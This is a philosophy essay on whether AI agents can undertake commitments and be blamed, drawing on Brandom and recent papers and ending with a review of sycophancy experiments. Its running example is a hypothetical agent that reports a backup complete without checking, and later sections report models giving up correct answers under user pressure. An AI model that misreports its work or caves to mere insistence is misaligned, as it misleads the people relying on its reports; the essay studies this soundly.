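Human beings need to be sensitive to approval and disapproval to acquire the capacity to follow moral norms reliably, but a robot might get it from its designers. If this argument is sound, the participation condition is false, since a robot could have this capacity and be unable to give a reason for anything. Gogoshin accepts that robots cannot feel guilt and that actively blaming them may never be appropriate, but she replies that being responsible, in the sense of being a blameworthy kind of agent, does not depend on whether active blame is appropriate.

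Step 3 does not follow from step 2. A doctor may see only a patient's symptoms, but she is trying to find out what disease he has. The owner likewise sees only what the colleague does, but drops her complaint if she learns that a manager had told the colleague the files were copies. Gogoshin says such explanations are unreliable and matter mainly when people decide on a punishment, but here the explanation also removes the owner's resentment. Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsibility. A swindler who has cheated customers for thirty years would then be less open to blame than a clerk who did it once, which is very hard to believe.

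### A reason to blame machines

Altehenger and Menges defend blaming AI systems without claiming that any AI system is blameworthy:

1. Blaming people does several valuable things.
2. If blaming another kind of thing would still do enough of them, we have a reason to blame that kind of thing.
3. Blaming AI systems would still do enough of them.
4. So we have a reason to blame AI systems.

They call this a pro tanto reason, meaning it counts in favour of blame but may be outweighed. It applies to systems that represent their surroundings, have goals and act on both. They think retribution gives us no such reason, because they see nothing good in harming the guilty and doubt that blame could harm present or near-future AI systems.

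Altehenger and Menges's main example is a self-driving car that puts a quick journey before the safety of pedestrians. Designers might build it to treat blame as feedback and change its behaviour. Even if they did not, pedestrians could protest to stand up for their own safety and to show bystanders which norms they accept. Users could stop relying on the car, much as an employer takes a task away from a careless butler. People could also discuss among themselves what the car did. Altehenger and Menges point out that we have valuable conversations about the wrongs of slaveholders, who are dead and cannot reply.

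But the slaveholders could answer when they acted, so the comparison does not show that blame has a point when its target could never answer. Some of these benefits don't even require a target with goals. A visitor who curses the broken thermostat in a care home shows others that he cares about the residents. Altehenger and Menges limit their conclusion to simple agents, but the value of signaling concern does not explain that limit, so their argument is open to the overextension objection.

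The argument does not depend on the participation condition, which concerns who can be blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges agree that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy, and they leave open whether an AI system could be. They think blaming the blameless is usually wrong because it harms them, so this objection may not apply to machines. They also admit that blaming a machine could distract people from a blameworthy designer or company.

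### Why keep the condition?

A forward-looking theorist who adopts the condition has to say why. If her reason is that blame works best on participants, the condition is only a rule of thumb, and she should drop it wherever blame works on a nonparticipant, such as a dog or a machine that treats reproaches as feedback. If she keeps the condition regardless of blame's effects, a dog is not blameworthy no matter how much good blaming it would do, and effects no longer explain who is blameworthy.

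The theorist can defend the appeal to what works by being more specific about the effect she wants. Suppose blame is justified by growth in the ability to answer for oneself, and not by just any improvement in conduct. A dog that stops stealing chops has not grown in this way, and neither has a machine that only becomes less likely to repeat an error. This is a sensible aim, because a colleague who understands why she should check files can deal with cases that nobody has trained her for. But blame also affects bystanders. If the father scolds the dog in front of his daughter, she may learn why it is wrong to take other people's food. The theorist must either allow this effect to justify blaming the dog or explain why only effects on the target count, and she cannot explain that by appealing to good effects.

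A forward-looking theorist who keeps the condition for its own sake can distinguish the purpose of a practice from the standards people apply within it. A university may hold exams to encourage students to learn, but the mark a student deserves depends on her answers, not on whether a higher mark would encourage her. John Rawls defended a similar division for punishment in 1955. On this view, good effects explain why people should call one another to account, while facts about a person and what she did determine whether she is blameworthy. Vargas's model suits this reply because it justifies a whole system of practices.

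A critic may ask what follows if a different practice would do more good. If firms found that accidents fell by half when they treated AI agents as blameworthy, they would have a good reason to keep doing so, but that would not make the agents blameworthy. People have extended the practice to strange targets before. McGeer mentions a felony trial in sixteenth-century France in which the rats of Autun were accused of stealing grain. The trial did not make rats a suitable kind of defendant, although their lawyer won the case without ever challenging their suitability.

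The theorist can say that firms and courts like these have started a different practice that merely looks like blame. I think she is right, but her answer depends on what blame is rather than what it achieves. She can therefore adopt the participation condition only if she uses good effects to explain why people should blame and relies on another theory to determine who is blameworthy. Schlick could not accept this division, because he wanted effects to determine who is responsible. McGeer would find it difficult too, since she holds that blame is appropriate only if it suits its main function of getting people to live up to norms. If a machine changed its conduct whenever someone reproached it, she would have to say whether it took the reproach as a moral demand or only as feedback.

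## Whether a language model can undertake a commitment

A machine can take a reproach as a demand, rather than just as feedback, only if it can owe someone an answer. On Brandom's account, speakers come to owe answers by undertaking commitments. Even a language model that writes well cannot take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons if it cannot undertake commitments.

Suppose the car-rental firm has replaced its backup program with an agent built on a language model. The agent copies the old disk but skips the folder of driving licences, because the engineer once told it to. It then messages the owner, "The backup is complete," and she wipes the old disk. The next morning she finds the licences gone and asks the agent how it could have told her the backup was complete. The agent replies that it relied on the completion message, that it ought to have compared the two disks,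 and that it takes the claim back. If the colleague had written these messages, the owner could hold her to them, expect her to help put things right, and blame her for not checking.

### Whether the words mean anything

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that language models produce only meaningless strings of marks. If so, a model cannot be committed to what it produces, because nobody can be committed to a meaningless string. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intention, which it cannot plausibly have. They also deny that a model can instead defer to other speakers, as a child does when learning the word "electron" from a textbook. They accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs, so on their view the owner could learn from the agent's message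 much as she learns from a warning light.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, replies that maps and diagrams have no intentions either, yet people draw inferences from them, correct them and act on them. But a map has a mapmaker, who did intend something. Pete Wolfendale, an independent philosopher, makes a better comparison when he likens the outputs of models to rumours, as Belshaw reports in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. A rumour that a firm is about to close may have changed so often that nobody intended the current version, but people can still understand it, doubt it and try to trace its source. Wolfendale adds that people also talk meaningfully about black holes or bowel cancer without first-hand knowledge, because they rely on communities of experts.

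The comparison is a good reason to think that the agent's message means something, but it also shows that little follows from that. The rumour may be false and may ruin the firm, but it has no obligation to answer to anyone. Wolfendale thinks that current models lack beliefs, intentions and a stable view of the world. He says that models are in the game without strictly playing it because, unlike people, they cannot be asked for reasons and change their views as a result.

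Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, raises a different obstacle. Drawing on the work of Judea Pearl, he argues that models cannot learn or understand causal relations. He holds that understanding other minds means having a causal theory of them, which might include the thought that the owner will wipe the disk because she believes the copy is complete. He concludes that models do not understand other minds and so cannot assert anything. His claim about causal relations is easier to accept for a system that has only processed text than for an agent that changes a setting, runs the backup again and receives the result, because such an agent can intervene, which is largely how people learn about causes.

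### Following norms or matching patterns

A sentence can be meaningful without committing anyone to anything. Before chatbots were common, philosophers argued that machines produce such sentences. When an online shop's software displays "You will like this book," customers often rely on it, and may cite it if a friend asks how they know they will like the book. But they cannot discuss the book with the software as they could with a bookseller. Some readers of Brandom concluded that a recommendation system makes no claims, because it takes on no duty to justify what it displays.

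This complaint, as it stands, does not apply to an agent that responds to "How do you know?" The critics also had a deeper objection, that to undertake a commitment is to adopt the attitude of taking oneself to be bound, and a recommendation system does not understand itself as standing in normative relations to anybody. They conceded that future systems might understand themselves this way, and that nobody knows exactly which abilities that would require.

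An article called "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" makes the case against chatbots, and Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends and extends it. The argument is roughly this:

1. To assert something is to undertake a commitment, and only someone who can follow the norms of inference can do that.
2. Conforming to a norm is not the same as following it.
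3. Language models have learned only statistical patterns, such as which words usually come after which.
4. So models conform to the norms of inference without following them, and they only simulate assertion.

The second premise is Brandom's rejection of regularism, which explains why a model's fluency does not settle whether it can undertake a commitment. Sambrotta accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but argues that a system could do all this without being bound by anything.

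The third premise is much weaker, because it describes only the first stage of training. In later stages developers may reward a whole answer because its code runs, and "the code must run" is not a rule about which words go together. The premise also conflicts with the gerrymandering argument behind the second premise. Sambrotta says that models respond only to "statistical norms governing token co-occurrence" (a token is a fragment of text). But if no record of behaviour can show that a system follows the norms of inference, no record can show that it follows norms about which words go together instead, since the agent's outputs fit both. So the argument establishes that the agent's behaviour does not *make* it a follower of the norms of inference, which is equally true of the colleague's behaviour.

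According to Brandom, the deciding factor in the colleague's case is that people treat what she does as correct or incorrect. People also treat what models do as correct or incorrect, on an enormous scale, when they train them.

### Whether training is a sanction

Brandom's new employee learns the checking rule because the others stop her when she forgets it. Developers correct a model by a less direct route. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, set out the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and say which they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives an answer *y* to a request *x* a score *r(x, y)*. They adjust the reward model to make this quantity as small as possible, on average:

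−ln σ( *r*(*x*, preferred answer) − *r*(*x*, other answer) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 and the other 0, the quantity is about 0.13. If it gives them the opposite scores, the quantity is about 2.13, so the developers' procedure pushes it to reverse them. They then adjust the language model to make this as large as possible, again on average:

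*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × (how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point)

The number β sets the price of moving, so that the model does not drift too far from the one they began with.

Suppose raters consistently prefer answers that admit a mistake when a user points one out. The reward model learns to score such answers highly, and the language model becomes more likely to produce them. This is probably part of why the agent apologised to the owner. Arai and Tsugawa see a normative dimension in such feedback. Raters do treat some answers as better than others, and the new employee may also change her habits before she understands why.

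Sambrotta replies that people who correct someone do more than sort her performances into good and bad. They take her to have undertaken a commitment and to be open to challenge because of it. A rater need not take the model to have claimed anything. She may be choosing between two answers as a fruit grower chooses between two apple trees, keeping the one with sweeter apples. Over the years, the grower's choices change what the trees tend to produce, but none of the trees has made a mistake. In the last stage of the method, the reward model scores the answers, so perhaps no person reads the answer and takes an attitude to it.

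Brandom's account of punishment supports the same conclusion. Punishment in his sense has to be bad for whoever receives it, and it is far from clear that changing a network's weights is bad for the network. A low score in training isn't one of his internal sanctions either, because it changes what the model is likely to produce but not what it is permitted to do.

Once the agent is at work, the owner could impose something closer to an internal sanction by leaving its login key in place and instructing it to delete nothing without the engineer's approval. The agent could still delete files, but it would no longer be supposed to do so without approval, just as the colleague is no longer supposed to after the manager withdraws her permission. Removing the key, by contrast, would only make deletion impossible. This still leaves the original question of whether the instruction binds the agent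 or merely makes deletions less likely.

So training by feedback looks like a change of dispositions rather than a sanction that creates a commitment. This does not show that a trained model can't have commitments. Correction also changes a child's dispositions, by changing her brain, and an equation describing that process would have no term for duties, like the two above. She becomes a participant in the practice because of what she can do afterwards and how others then treat her, and a model's defenders can say the same about a model.

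### If it can play the game, is it in?

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an AI system belongs in the space of reasons as long as it can play Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons, and that the extreme complexity of a deep neural network does not disqualify it. This fits his earlier view that normative attitudes are only dispositions, which an engineer could in principle build into an automaton.

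A diagnostic system too complex for anyone to follow would be no more opaque, in the relevant sense, than a human consultant if it gave reasons that people could check and withdrew its diagnosis when those reasons failed. Some philosophers infer that when software reports a disease that no examination has revealed, and nobody can follow the calculation, a doctor should hesitate to treat the report as evidence at all. But nobody can follow what happens in a consultant's brain either. Patients who ask a consultant for her reasons want something like "the shadow on the scan has grown since March", which they can check against the scan. Marchettoni therefore thinks that his conclusion reopens the debate about how transparent algorithms need to be.

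Brandom gives this side some encouragement. In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008) he views the Turing test favourably. A machine passes this test if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He also distinguishes sentience from sapience. Sambrotta explains sentience as the conscious awareness that lets animals find their way around, guided by their needs. Sapience is the ability to grasp concepts and reason with them. Most philosophers assume that sapience requires sentience, but Sambrotta mentions a recent proposal that it may not, Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026), which takes an inferentialist approach to language models.

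There is a good argument for this proposal within Brandom's theory. If the parrot lacks only the ability to tell what follows from something's being red, then a system that can make such inferences seems to have what matters, whether or not it sees or feels anything. Sambrotta answers that nothing can grasp concepts without being accountable in some way, and that models are not accountable at all. He is right that Brandom requires more than correct inferences. But something can be accountable for its claims without having feelings, so Sambrotta still has to say what models lack besides sentience.

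In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further than Marchettoni, without relying on Brandom. They start from plain observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. Because they hold that mental states come in networks, they conclude from these observations that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, goals and knowledge. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), their defence remains neutral about consciousness.

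Cappelen and Dever identify two mistakes in their opponents that bear on commitment. In what they call the "just an X" fallacy, a critic shows that a model predicts text and concludes that it *just* predicts text, which is like concluding that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he plays basketball. The critic may also claim that prediction explains everything the model does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, she is no longer a sceptic, and if it doesn't, she has assumed her conclusion. Sambrotta's third premise is open to this charge.

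However, one of their examples can also be used against them. They rightly point out that a hundred-dollar bill is not just dyed linen and cotton. But nothing in the cloth makes it worth a hundred dollars, and a perfect forgery is worth nothing, because the bill gets its value from its place in a practice. Someone who thinks commitments are like money can agree that predicting text does not rule out undertaking commitments, and still ask what gives the agent a place in the practice.

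The other mistake is the performance-existence fallacy, inferring from poor performance that an ability is missing. Children invent things, wander off mid-conversation and refuse to defend what they say, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. The warning applies to commitments in particular, because someone who breaks a promise has still made one. If the agent abandons a claim it ought to have defended, it may still have commitments but keep them badly. But if it never kept any commitments, others would have no reason to credit it with them.

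Even if Cappelen and Dever are right about the agent's mind, they have not shown that the agent owes the owner anything. A dog may believe that its master is out without owing anyone a justification, and a firm can owe its customers a refund without having a mind of its own.

### Having a place and owning a claim

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that undertaking a commitment depends on standing within a practice of mutual assessment, not on a model's abilities. In such a practice, others can challenge and sanction a speaker, and she bears the consequences if they stop accepting her word. He considers exchanges with a model one-sided, since only people enforce standards of correctness and answer for what happens, and a message has whatever standing its human readers give it. He concludes that no behaviour could prove that a model is committed, just as no amount of legal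 skill makes someone a judge, and that even accurately reporting its own internal states would not bring a model into the practice.

This account explains why better models have not ended the debate. But it is hard to explain, on this account, why people haven't already given models a place in the practice. The owner challenges the agent, restricts its access after an error and stops relying on its reports. If treating the agent this way is enough, then it is already a participant, and a thermostat could become one too. If it is not enough, the agent itself must lack something, so evidence about the agent matters after all. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place, but he would need to say what such an institution could do that the owner can't.

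Leighton thinks a language model can have norm-sensitivity, the ability to track norms and adjust to them, but lacks norm-responsibility, the ability to recognise that they bind oneself. In one of his examples, a user asks a model what Paris is known for, hears about the Eiffel Tower, and explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan town. Because it has responded to a correction, Leighton counts it as taking part in linguistic practice. He calls its sentences "commitment-apt", meaning that they can function as claims in a discussion. But the model does not recognise the mistake as its own, which Leighton calls "adjustment without ownership", and it may make the same error in a new conversation.

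Leighton considers two features of recent systems that might close this gap: many models now generate reasoning before they answer, and some can retrieve notes from earlier conversations. He replies that having a record of what one said is different from treating it as one's own. A model may reason to one verdict today and the opposite verdict tomorrow without anything pushing it to reconcile them, whereas a person who came across her own earlier reasoning would feel she had to explain what had changed.

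Leighton states this requirement in a testable form. A system would have to identify earlier reasoning as its own, treat that reasoning as limiting what it may now claim, and take responsibility for resolving conflicts by defending, revising or retracting something. Suppose the firm's agent reads in its notes that it called the backup complete. If it compares the disks before anyone complains, finds that the licences are missing, and tells the owner that its earlier report was wrong, that looks a lot like ownership by Leighton's test.

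He would probably say that the agent still has no self-conscious relation to its words. But he also says that the gap is conceptual and that better training will not close it, which is hard to combine with his claim to be discussing current systems and not what artificial ones could ever do. If the gap lies in how a system handles its earlier claims, better training might well close it. If it lies in a lack of self-consciousness that need not show in anything the system does, then the new conversation and the conflicting verdicts are not evidence of the gap.

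Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried a small version of such a test on one answer from the model Claude Sonnet, about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. When he stipulated a finding that conflicted with one of the answer's premises, the model remained coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". One answer from one model can't support much, and Muhammad concludes only that such explanations are tools within our space of reasons and not yet clear cases of participation.

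### Positions in between

Several philosophers have tried to describe what models do without either calling it assertion or dismissing it. Sambrotta discusses most of these proposals, mainly to reject them.

Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024) suggest that chatbots make *proto-assertions*, which place them, like young children, between things that cannot assert and full speakers. Sambrotta objects that a child partially grasps inferential norms, while a model responds to norms of a different kind. This objection relies on his weak third premise. A better objection is that adults treat a child's remarks as claims partly so that she will learn to make claims, and she does. The owner can treat the agent as a speaker for a year without changing the network, although its developers may use such conversations to train a successor. So a model may resemble a young child in what it can do now without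 being on its way to becoming a full speaker.

According to Sambrotta, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn hold that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and others can sanction it. The agent's backup reports plausibly have that function, since the firm installed the agent partly to produce them. Whether anyone can sanction the agent depends on what counts as a sanction. People can sanction even a thermometer if they only have to stop trusting it, but they probably cannot sanction the agent if a sanction has to hurt. Brandom's internal sanctions suggest an intermediate standard, under which the agent would have to register that its reports now count for less. For example, it might stop presenting them as sufficient and ask the engineer to confirm them. Sambrotta accepts both requirements but thinks a system could meet them and still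 fail to respond to norms as norms.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory points out that chatbot outputs should be meaningless on widely accepted theories, yet people learn from them, and it may sometimes be more rational to trust a chatbot than a person. Mallory proposes that people engage with chatbots as they do with a fiction, using make-believe to learn about something real. Someone who says that a town is in the heel of Italy treats the country as a boot, but she is telling her listener where to find the town. The owner might similarly treat the agent as having made a claim, in order to find out about the disk.

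The make-believe account describes many exchanges well, and people can join in such a game without noticing, as most do when they speak of the heel of Italy. Cappelen and Dever reject the idea that we are only pretending when we say that ChatGPT understands us. Whoever is right about understanding, make-believe does not create real commitments. An actor who promises on stage to repay a loan owes nothing after the performance. If the owner only pretends that the agent has made a claim, she can't hold anyone to it when the licences turn out to be missing, unless somebody outside the game takes responsibility for it.

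Sambrotta combines the idea of make-believe with J. L. Austin's theory of how speech acts fail. He argues that a model's "assertion" fails because there is no agent to undertake the commitment, just as a wedding fails if the person conducting it has no authority to marry anyone. He calls such outputs *degenerate speech acts*. The label fits a message that nobody vouches for, but it fits the backup report less well because the firm chose to have an agent send such reports and chose to act on them.

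On the theory of *proxy assertion*, a machine's output can be somebody else's assertion, as a letter drafted by a secretary is her employer's. Sambrotta objects that in a typical conversation, a chatbot speaks for no identifiable person or body. That seems right when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about backups at home, but not when a firm lets an agent write to its customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

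### Who would be committed

If the message about the backup committed someone, they should be able to withdraw the claim and do something about the loss. There are at least four candidates, and "the AI" may refer to any of the first three.

| Candidate | Could it withdraw the claim? | Could it make good the loss? | Could others fittingly blame it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | No, since nothing said in one conversation changes it | No | Hardly, since it keeps no track of what it has told anyone |
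| One conversation | Yes, while it continues | Only with the tools that the firm provides | Only if it can appreciate an objection |
| The character | Only through whichever model produces its lines | Only if someone gives it the means | Perhaps only within the make-believe |
| The car-rental firm | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it or its staff were careless |

**The trained model** is a large set of numbers that developers run in many conversations at once. The owner may read in one conversation that the backup is complete while the engineer reads in another that half the records are missing. A scorekeeper who kept one score for the model would have to attribute both claims to it and, because they are incompatible, remove its entitlement to each. With thousands of users, the model would soon be entitled to almost nothing. A bank with thousands of clerks faces a similar problem, but its managers can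 find out what the clerks said and decide which of them spoke for the bank. Nothing in the trained model does this. An apology to the owner in one conversation doesn't change what the model outputs in the others. Its developers can retrain it, but they would be correcting a product, and the model would not have retracted anything.

**One conversation** is a better candidate. The claim, the owner's challenge and the apology all appear in the same text, and the agent's later messages can depend on them. So a scorekeeper can treat the claim as standing until the agent withdraws it. But the conversation may be over by the time anyone discovers the loss. A customer who discarded his own papers because of the report may return a month later to a new conversation with no record of the old one.

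A colleague with severe amnesia could write down every promise she makes and read her notebook each morning. If she treated the entries as binding, others could rely on her, and it would be odd to say that her promises lapse overnight. An agent might manage the same if it treated its notes as binding. But the engineer can also copy the agent's conversation and continue it twice, which never happens to the colleague. The agent may then stand by its claim in one copy and withdraw it in the other. The owner could perhaps count both copies as continuing the same commitment, but she would then have to decide which one can release her from relying on it.

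**The character** is the figure the model presents, perhaps with a name and a cheerful manner. It can outlast any conversation. If the firm replaced the model with one from another developer and kept the name, customers who had trusted the old reports would probably complain to the same character about the new ones. On Mallory's account, make-believe assigns the commitment to the character, who says that the backup is complete, turns out to be wrong, and apologises.

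A company is in some sense an invention of the law, yet it has real debts, so being partly invented does not by itself prevent the character from undertaking a commitment. But a company is backed by officers, accounts and courts, and the character has no comparable backing. It can give customers only what the firm supplies, and it retracts an assertion only if the current model happens to generate the right words. If the owner gave the character a budget and told the staff to honour its agreements, customers would have a real claim, but it would be on the firm, which had agreed to act under another name.

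The firm can do everything the case requires. It can tell customers that the report was wrong, ask them to send in their licences again, and pay them for the trouble. It took the risk of relying on the agent, and it may owe compensation even if nobody there was careless. But blame depends on what particular people did. The engineer may be at fault for leaving an old setting in place without telling anyone, and the owner for wiping the disk on the basis of a single message. Leighton also assigns responsibility to developers for how they train a model and for disclosing its known limitations. If the developers knew that their model often reported success without checking, and said nothing, they bear some blame too.

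But the firm's commitment does not show that the agent has none. When a clerk promises a customer a refund, she commits the firm, and she is also answerable herself if she knew that the firm never gives refunds. A printed price label also commits the shop, but nobody thinks the label itself has an obligation. The firm would be responsible for the backup report whether the agent is like the clerk or like the label. Even if machines could assert things, the vouching that Sparrow and Flenady describe would still be useful, because customers want somebody who can pay as well as somebody who can explain.

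If any part of the AI could hold a commitment alongside the firm, it would most likely be a long-running agent with its own records, rather than the trained model or the character. The owner could give such an agent a standing duty to report its earlier errors, some authority to repair them, and the right to dispute her complaints. It could then withdraw a claim and help compensate for the loss. To be a fitting target of blame, it would also have to be able to tell a good objection from mere insistence.

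## How language models behave when their claims are challenged

Experimenters can check, at least in part, whether a system can tell a good objection from mere insistence. Brandom's scorekeeping rules suggest that check and three others. Suppose the car-rental firm's agent has told the owner that the backup is complete:

1. Does it give up the claim when she shows it that a folder is missing, and keep the claim when she only says that she doubts it?
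2. If it gives up the claim, does it also stop telling customers that the firm has a second copy of their licences?
3. When it explains why it called the backup complete, is that really why?
4. After admitting that it should have compared the two disks, does it compare them next time?

No human colleague does all of this reliably, so we can conclude little from a model's failures without asking what we would think of a person who failed in the same way.

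### Giving way to reasons and giving way to pressure

Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to give way to a user's view whether or not the user has offered a good reason. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues asked models a question and then asked whether they were sure of their answer. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the models reversed their answers about 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

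A low reversal rate would not have been good news in itself, because a model that never changed its mind about anything would score perfectly. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore measured good and bad changes of mind separately. They tested four small models that anyone can download, using questions about common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and arithmetic. When a model's first answer was right, they suggested a wrong one and asked if it was sure. When its first answer was wrong, they gave it a reference note with evidence for the right one. They also tried presenting the same note as the user's own opinion. These are the averages over the four kinds of question:

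| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer, given the note | Corrected a wrong answer, given the note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones on evidence. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder. Still, if a colleague behaved like this, the owner would learn almost nothing from her retractions, because she would take back a true report as readily as a false one. Qwen3 is much closer to what the scorekeeping rules require. But the averages don't show that all four models did poorly on questions about common misconceptions, where they corrected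 fewer than one wrong answer in five when given the note.

All four models also gave the evidence less weight when it was presented as the user's opinion. This is partly reasonable, since a reference note usually has more authority than a person's opinion. It is harder to excuse in the Llama models, which abandoned correct answers when the user merely suggested different ones.

Ma and colleagues then tried to correct the fault by training each model to favour the better of two replies to a challenge. After Llama 3.1 was trained to stand by right answers to fact-checking questions, it gave way to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often. Training it to accept evidence had the opposite effect on the arithmetic questions, where it corrected its mistakes 15 points more often but also gave up right answers nearly 12 points more often.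 Training a model for both at once reduced the conflict between the two aims but didn't remove it. Qwen3, which had the least room to improve, gave way to pressure more often after being trained to resist it.

Ma and colleagues found that many of the same components inside the models drove both the changes of answer prompted by reasons and those prompted by pressure. This suggests that the models have something like a general readiness to switch answers, which either can trigger. But one would expect some overlap anyway, because both kinds of change involve replacing one answer with another.

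The kind of pressure also affects how models respond. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compares five ways of pressing a wrong answer on models that work with images as well as text. Flat assertions distorted the models' reasoning the most, more than appeals to authority or to what other people think. When the user kept up the pressure, flat assertions produced sycophantic answers 51.69% of the time. An authority's word is at least some reason to reconsider, so a model that was weighing reasons would presumably have given it more weight than a flat assertion.

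Some of what researchers count as sycophancy is more defensible. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) describes an experiment in which the user stated a mistaken belief. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen changed 56.1% of its initially uncertain answers to the user's wrong one, and Doubao changed 39.8%. But Brandom's rules allow a listener to adopt a claim on the speaker's authority unless there is some reason not to, and people who have no idea of the answer often do this. Giving up an answer one already had grounds for is a more serious failure.

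Giving way to a follow-up challenge is also harder to train away than following a hint. When a hint came before the model's answer, the training method in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reduced the hint's influence by 15 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested. It reduced giving way to a follow-up challenge by only 0 to 4 points. The second result is the one that matters for scorekeeping, because only a follow-up challenge requires a model to defend a claim it has already made.

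### How far a challenge should move a model

Ma and colleagues count only complete changes of answer, but a good objection may justify becoming less confident without changing one's mind. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, calculated how far an objection ought to move a model. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a certain city and recorded the probability it gave to each. Then they told it that another model, with a stated record of accuracy, had chosen the same answer or the opposite one, or they told it nothing about the other model's choice. (The other model did not exist.)

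Suppose the first model is 80% confident in answer *b*, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses *a*. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that *b* is right should now be:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

So an ideal reasoner would lose some confidence but keep its answer. When Google's Gemma 3 12B could not see its earlier answer, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under the theorem. In the example, a shift of that size would take its confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to *a*. Advice that agreed with it moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

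The model was also more likely to keep an earlier answer if it could see it. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer in 39.2% of cases if the answer was visible and 85% if it was hidden. Psychologists have found a similar attachment to past choices in people. Kumaran and colleagues could separate this tendency from oversensitivity because they could measure a model's confidence and then hide its answer from it, whereas a person would remember the answer. GPT-4o showed both tendencies.

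These models are now old, and those that Ma and colleagues tested are very small. Anthropic publishes an audit of its larger and newer models, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarises. Over roughly 4,000 investigations of each model, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.60 for sycophancy and Opus 5 scored 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The audit counts unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition as sycophancy, so grovelling would raise a model's score. But Anthropic was evaluating its own models, and a low score doesn't show that a model revises its claims when the user is right.

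People give way to pressure as well. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, volunteers heard a group of actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and in about a third of the trials they agreed with the group. Many said afterwards that they had known the right answer all along. Nobody inferred that the volunteers were incapable of making claims. If a colleague gave way 70% of the time, the owner would think her spineless or dishonest, and both are criticisms of someone who takes part in giving and asking for reasons.

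### Taking back what followed from a claim

Brandom's rule for disavowing a claim requires a speaker to also drop whatever depended on it. An experiment that ends with one revised answer cannot show whether a model does this. The firm's agent might agree that the licences are missing and then, two messages later, tell a customer that her licence is safe. To catch this, an experimenter would have to get a model to draw several conclusions from a claim, defeat the claim, and later ask about the conclusions without mentioning the claim. Some studies of longer conversations have found that models change position and lose accuracy as the pressure continues. But as *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* points out, these studies mostly record whether a model kept or changed its answer, so they cannot distinguish a firm defence from one full of apologies.

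Muhammad looked more closely at what a model takes back, though only in his one conversation with Claude Sonnet about banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends, which took place in November 2025 and appeared in a student journal. He treated the model's short answer as a set of commitments:

- Adults should generally be free to choose their own relationships and technologies.
- AI companions can bring "genuine comfort" to people who are isolated or socially anxious.
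- They also carry risks, including dependency, social withdrawal and loss of privacy.
- So governments should regulate them and not ban them.

Muhammad's first probe used stronger language to ask the model to reconsider, including "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model accepted that these were serious concerns and cited them as reasons for stricter regulation, but it still opposed a ban because governments regulate social media, gaming and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate lonely people, those people's choices are less free, so the model should have gone back to its first commitment. He has a point, since the model had agreed that manipulation was a real risk. But his prompt described the issue in harsher terms without adding evidence, and a model that abandoned its conclusion for that reason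 would fail the test of pressure.

The second probe stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and damage their mental health. The model replied that such findings would "directly contradict" the benefits it had mentioned. It compared the companions to addictive substances and conceded that a ban would become "more defensible". But it never said its earlier claim about comfort was false, and it kept returning to what would follow *if* the data showed serious harm. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a rational agent would revise its view, but did not revise its own view.

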